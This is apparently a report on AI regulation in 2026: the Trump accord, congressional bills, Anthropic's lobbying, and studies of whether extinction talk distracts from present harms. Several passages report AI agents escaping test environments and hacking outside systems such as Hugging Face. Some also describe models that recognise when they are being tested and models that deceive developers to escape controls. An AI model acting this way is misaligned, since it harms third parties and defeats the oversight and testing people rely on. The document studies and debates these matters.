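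The signatories could agree because they asked only about procedure. They took no position on whether the reviews should be stricter and named no particular harm. They argued that a government with the power to keep a model from the public had to disclose the standards it applied, though it could withhold some parts for security reasons, and that Congress needed to see the framework if it was going to write one into law. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture".

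That warning had more substance than the one critics had made against Altman's licensing proposal in 2023. A start-up can prepare for even an expensive test if the threshold is published, but not if only its larger rivals know it.

### The staff petition and Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI agents had coordinated to hack Hugging Face, and their developers did not notice at the time. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Meta also disclosed an incident.

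These incidents did not fit easily into the old division between present and future harms. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim of something an AI system had already done, the kind of case critics of the pause letter had asked for. The system's behaviour was also a small-scale example of what those who warned of existential risk had predicted.

After the OpenAI escape in July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies petitioned the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Outsiders had written the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories asked the laboratories to stop. This time the laboratories' own employees asked the government for help, presumably because no company wanted to slow down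 alone.

On 7 September Pachocki said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. The next day Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and asked other researchers to reconsider their work. He used "self-improving" to describe AI that can do the research needed to build better AI, which might then advance faster than people could follow.

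Coxon also wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

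Hubinger's figure, like Amodei's 10% to 25%, is a personal judgement, and nobody can check it the way they can check an error rate. Axios took the warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is easier to assess, because he leads the team that would be expected to have one.

### Why the equity mattered

Critics answered, as they had in 2023, that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the largest companies. More money was at stake this time, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. An employee with shares in Anthropic would gain if a warning persuaded investors that the company's models were extraordinarily powerful.

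Coxon gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay for six months before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but they had worked for years and presumably had vested shares.

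His case against the marketing charge is incomplete because he still holds equity in OpenAI. If warnings of doom raise the value of every leading laboratory, he could profit from his own. But he had accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives and urged its staff to reconsider their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with trying to support its share price. Forfeiting other equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't establish that he was right or what motivated Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs.

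In the interview Coxon was more measured than in his posts. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at the company justify pressing ahead. He also said that models now routinely recognise when somebody is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave after release, which is a problem for any law that relies on testing them beforehand.

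In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus largely so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. The warning was therefore more legal protection than advertising, but it does show that Anthropic did not expect talk of extinction to scare investors away.

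### Distrust of the companies, belief in the danger

Within days, more than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about one million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument and points to the backlash against data centres, which had given the public a reason to distrust the industry before Coxon posted. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates.

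Lichtenberg also suggests that this was partly an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI will kill people.

Politicians reacted quickly. Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law to ban superintelligent models. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He compared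 the situation with social media, where Congress had failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

Trump was not persuaded. In early September he had deflected questions about safety and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. His officials had just won unanimous support in the G20 group of large economies for guidelines that recommend lighter regulation of AI.

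Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, gave the response that departed furthest from the arguments of 2023. Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could "really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them when they said the technology was dangerous. In the same statement, *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group demanded strict rules that would hold companies accountable for "the harm they've already done" and prevent future harm. Greer wanted legislators to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

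Greer could consistently distrust the executives and believe their warning, because a company usually has more to lose by admitting that its product is dangerous than by proposing a remedy, which it can design to suit itself. She also did not have to rely on their word, because the summer's incidents had already happened. Her position includes the argument about regulatory capture but not the distraction argument. She used "existential" much as Kamala Harris had in London, calling unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself".

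Sceptics also had an argument that did not depend on anyone's motives. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter misleading, had already made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and reject the idea of it as a superintelligent being that people must learn to contain. They distinguish a model's benchmark scores from its usefulness in real work, and expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change.

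Their main remedy for catastrophic risks is to make society better able to withstand damage and recover from it. This is sensible for a danger like Mythos, because better-defended networks resist hackers no matter who made the model they use. It offers less to someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, since a society cannot recover from extinction. As in 2023, the main disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will soon build a system that nobody can control.

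### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was Trump's new name for all AI, and he told federal agencies to use it from the same day. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had accepted the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

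Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
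2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The passage about hacking responded to events that summer. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The passage also put a version of loss of control into a document signed by a president whose officials had avoided the phrase. Mascellino's account does not list discrimination, children's safety or jobs among the risks.

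The accord created no legal requirements or penalties. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Critics attacked the self-policing in particular, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

On the day the accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but the company appoints the committee and pays the auditor, and nobody outside the company can punish either for being lenient.

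Trump's supporters saw the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang said "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported.

A better argument for the accord is that it was reached quickly and included outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. Six companies promised these audits, including Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. For a critic who wants audits, a voluntary promise is better than none, as long as Congress does not treat it as a reason not to act.

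The original accord had no dates. The task force that oversees it, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, another sign that the White House now handled frontier AI as a security matter. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

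| What each company agreed to | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

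The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI for Musk's side. The wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is weakest on the board committee, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' deadline for hiring them falls a month before the deadline for adopting the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

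Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing a date. But anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day, whereas most of the promises made in 2023 could not be checked this way. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, but a case seems unlikely because Andrew Ferguson, who voted to cancel the commission's order against Rytr, is a vice-chair of the task force.

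### Anthropic's draft bill

Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict, Huamani reported. The company's lobbying conflicts with that priority. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). New York's law uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk, but they determine what a company must plan for and report rather than what the government may block.

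In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that the company's business interests had won. He also feared that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". Anthropic had reason to want clear limits on a power the administration had recently used against it without published rules. That explains why it wanted a threshold, but not why it chose one so high, especially when Amodei was calling for mandatory government vetting before release.

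### Three bills in Congress

The first serious federal bill on frontier models grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said much the same in a report carried by ArcaMax. He liked its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought states had done far more for child safety and consumers.

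The draft was stricter than the state laws on one point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an event could count as a "critical safety incident" under the draft even if it harmed nobody, whereas in New York a theft of model weights counts only after somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape their controls.

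Obernolte and Trahan turned the part about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July. Under the bill, the government would license independent organisations to check the largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A violation that lasted 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supported the bill, pointed out that an official could also suspend a model's development or deployment.

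Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

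| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Harms in view | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Dangers of the most advanced AI | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security; harm to third parties |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
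| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model | The government |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model without approval | Internal or external use of a dangerous model; growth in capabilities above a set rate |

MONITOR comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. If Congress passed it, a company that the government refused could at least cite a statute. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump had wanted something like this.

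The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three because it would regulate how companies develop AI before a product exists. CAISI, the government's testing body, could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the first to deal directly with what the July petitioners asked for. Jacobs presented it in more familiar terms, saying "No industry gets to police itself" and pointing to models that "hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

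The Hugging Face hack, which California officials decided did not have to be reported under SB 53, shows how the proposals differ. It happened in an internal test, so MONITOR's approval requirement, which applies only when a company wants to release a model, might have applied too late. FRONTIER as introduced in July also required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but a theft of test answers might not have qualified. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested the model before OpenAI used it internally. If the model had hacked Hugging Face anyway, OpenAI would have been liable, because the draft holds developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

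The three bills would do little for someone unfairly rejected by hiring software, because they cover the most advanced models, not small programs that rank CVs. That person would depend on existing discrimination law and any state protections, which the bills would leave in place. This is a large concession compared with the moratorium of 2025, and it probably helps explain why Maloy, a Republican from Utah, could support the SAFE AI Act. She praised it for leaving room for her state's own safeguards.

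CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that regulators had already come to agree on having companies publish safety frameworks. The three bills go further because each would also let the government block a model. Even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature to enact them, and he has said that the companies should police themselves.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the act became law in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. The commerce secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

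## Studies of whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms

The distraction argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, an expert from the arts and humanities said that books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell such good stories about superintelligence that it becomes easy to discuss, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. After the extinction statement of May 2023, the editors of the journal Nature went further and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

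The argument is about cause and effect. It implies that if people talked less about extinction, present harms would receive more of something they now lack. Critics have meant at least four different things by this:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, fraud or lost jobs.
- **News coverage:** articles about extinction take space that editors would otherwise give to present harms.
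- **Research:** money and talented people go to the study of extinction instead of the study of present harms.
- **Policy:** legislators and officials spend their time on rules against future catastrophes and neglect rules against present harms.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, voters may still worry about biased hiring software even if their legislature spends its only AI hearing of the year on loss of control over AI.

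The word "distraction" also implies a judgement about which risk is bigger. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everybody within a decade would welcome a legislator's shift of attention to extinction. Measuring whether attention moved therefore can't settle whether it should have.

### The argument's premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises. According to one, talk of existential risk has four effects:

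1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

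Critics of the displacement claim are most persuasive about causes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and probably explains much of the fear as well. Technology executives had money and political access before anyone asked them about extinction. In other industries, such as tobacco and energy, executives who dominated policy debates usually downplayed risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes and other present harms.

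Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, since one fear about a technology can make people more alert to its other dangers. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort on cleaning training data, which a person worried about loss of control may think useless.

Their evidence about companies is weaker. They point out that Sundar Pichai of Google called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it, but the company could still prefer legislators to discuss more remote risks.

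The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest way for distraction to happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had argued in 2023 that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If so, talk of extinction could crowd out concern about present harms without any hype, scheming executives or extra investment. Doubts about the four effects therefore leave much of the distraction argument unanswered. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute and so is not a neutral judge of its reasoning, though readers can check that reasoning themselves.

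### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on any of the four claims comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one.

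The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

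Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's *capability* to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed *likelihood* (how probable the outcome was within ten years) with *impact* (how much it would matter if it happened), so they asked about the two separately in the second study. In the third study, they used all three measures.

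The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
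| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
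| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although only one rise was significant. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

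The exception is the second study's fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance and which a critic could reasonably call a distraction effect. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its published p-value before adjustment (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall that large. But the third study recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that extinction headlines make British readers take present harms a little less seriously.

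The design also let participants give both kinds of risk a high rating, whereas an editor with limited space or a senator with limited time has to choose between them. Participants read five headlines on a single occasion, not several years of coverage. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effects may come from reading anything about AI, rather than from what the headlines said. These limits do not make the result wrong, but it applies only to the claim about public concern, because a survey experiment does not measure how legislators spend their time or what funders choose to support.

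Hoes described the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that people who discuss distant dangers do not automatically pay less attention to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and cites the study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". This is too strong a verdict on the whole argument, but it fairly summarizes what happened to most of the participants' ratings.

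### Worry and action

Campaigners have asked instead whether talk of extinction moves people to act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned message experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight conditions each, in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered, randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI.

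Extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to human relationships 38. These scores are not percentages of readers who would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a survey answer. The answers also changed with the news, with more people writing about the safety of children in the week when the scandal over Grok's sexual images peaked.

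An American test gave a similar ranking. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages.

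Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid progress in AI implausible, and they engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own experience. The test does not show which of these explains the result. Messages about weapons of mass destruction count somewhat against the first, because they also concern mass death but scored better. The third fits the ranking best, since most people have had a job or know a child.

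Each theme had only three messages, so the results depend a good deal on wording. One message about mental health, in which a user says that AI "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", pulled down the average for its theme. The method also measures only relative appeal, so the least compelling message might still move some people. The authors work for the Seismic Foundation and other campaign and communications groups. They take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand rules against it, so the result does not obviously serve their interests.

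Whether a message about extinction distracts people from other harms is a separate question from whether it mobilises them to act. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe and mostly kept their other worries, but people can believe a warning without acting on it. A message could also lead people to protest while making them stop thinking about discrimination.

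The experiments suggest that existential-risk advocates can talk about extinction without making most people indifferent to bias, but that such talk is unlikely to produce a mass movement. The poor results on mobilisation also make it less likely that frightened voters will push legislators towards what critics consider the wrong problem. Legislators could still be distracted, because a campaign can persuade politicians without persuading the public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit whose YouTube channel has few viewers, won the public support of more than 100 members of the UK Parliament.

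Both message tests also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked outside companies and more than 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's warning. If people respond to dangers they can picture, extinction may since have become easier to campaign on, but neither test could have measured that change.

### Opinion pages and search data

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Three readers sorted these 74 by their main argument. They classed 31 as about short-term risk, such as unreliable facial recognition in policing, and 11 as about long-term risk, which meant hypothetical or existential dangers. The other 32 did not make risk a central point.

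After ChatGPT appeared, warnings about both short-term and long-term risk became more common, but pieces about short-term risk increased more. A strong version of the distraction argument implies the opposite. Only a very small group wrote about extinction. No politician, nongovernmental organisation or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

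Two of the articles suggest how the subjects may interact. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten ran a piece that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose headline translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The second was probably a reply to the first or to others like it. If so, an article about extinction prompted one about present harms, even though Moa Johansson, who wrote the second, was complaining about distraction. Johansson is also a co-author of the study, and her colleagues classified the article in her place.

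The study covers one country and a small number of texts. The researchers divided the articles among the three readers, so the results depend on individual judgements about what counts as long-term. Opinion pages also differ from news pages because outsiders choose the subject and editors only accept or refuse it.

Even a much larger study would face the main difficulty, which is that counting articles cannot show what editors would have published if they had not covered extinction. Suppose a newspaper publishes 60 articles about present harms one year and 120 the next, while articles about extinction rise from none to 60. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 100% to two thirds. Coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have published more than 120 articles about present harms.

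In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed a larger collection of text to study how people make sense of AI: 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and almost 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They found recurring disputes over how developers should build AI, whether it has something like a mind, and whether to slow it down. They did not test whether one subject displaced another, but researchers could use such a collection to track articles on bias in the weeks after the pause letter.

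Swoboda and colleagues rely instead on indicators that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, gathered in late 2023. After the extinction warnings of that spring, Google searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute, mostly stayed about level or rose. The critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

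Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general excitement about AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. For most other subjects, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Both falls would be expected if the distraction argument were right, though people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimates are also valid only if no hidden cause, such as a lawsuit in the news, affected both kinds of search. Grunewald considered each indicator weak on its own, which seems right. Searches also reflect what readers were curious about more than what newspapers printed.

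### Money and researchers

The distraction argument, as applied to research, is partly about funding. Too many AI papers come from company laboratories or from academic groups with a disproportionate amount of industry funding, according to a Scientific American article that urged readers to put present harms first. That is a serious concern, but industry money could distort research even without any talk of extinction.

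Foundation grants from 2023 show no sign of a sudden loss of funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, went from $1 million for three years to $1.1 million for two. Yearly support almost quadrupled for the League and rose by about two thirds for DAIR. But these figures cover only one donor and two recipients, and the foundation may have begun planning the grants before the extinction statement. They also would not show a fall in later years or among less famous organisations.

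The largest study of the researchers themselves, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. It started with 102,329 conference papers, kept those containing any of 216 keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

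They then connected people who had written papers together. Chains of at most five co-authorship links joined 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same people, the figure was 21.5%. By this measure, the two groups are moderately separated.

The paper also reports that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, and presents this as a sign that contact between them is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in any research network. The fields may also overlap more than the headline figure suggests, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

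A network of this kind cannot show displacement. Two fields that seldom collaborate might be competing for the same grants and doctoral students, or they might recruit from different places and take nothing from each other. The paper describes the distraction argument as one source of the division and says explicitly that it does not judge the argument. Testing it would require tracing funding and careers to find out whether funders cut their support for work on discrimination when they began funding work on extinction, or whether students who chose safety would otherwise have chosen ethics.

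### What state committees wrote about

Some policymakers have adopted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. A focus on some present harms can also lead a government to neglect others. The article adds that the committee's list is a poor guide to AI harms in the global South, where disinformation had already done damage in countries such as Kenya before chatbots arrived.

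The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as a climate summit discusses warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies sell the same biased software in many countries.

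*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, July 2026) examines a broader sample, from American states. By then, 31 states had set up committees to examine AI, and 18 of the committees had published reports. The study recorded every risk that the reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic.

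| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
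| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |

No committee discussed AI pursuing its own goals, the idea behind most fears of losing control. Vermont's report dates from 2020, but most of the others appeared after the pause letter and the extinction statement, so those committees could have taken up the subject. In these reports, at least, concern about extinction did not displace concern about discrimination.

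Nevertheless, few committees mentioned concentrated power or damage to the environment, two present harms that "Stochastic Parrots" had raised. Optimism about AI is a more likely reason for these omissions than fear of extinction. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to promote economic growth, and in many sectors the reports discussed AI's benefits at greater length than its risks. They named no risks for agriculture. The choice of advisers may also have contributed. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

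Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with research is uneven, because the repository's compilers chose documents written to classify risks, while some of the committees mainly wanted to know how state agencies could use AI. One researcher matched the risks to the categories, in discussion with the others. And a report that never mentions loss of control cannot show how much attention discrimination gets when a committee considers both.

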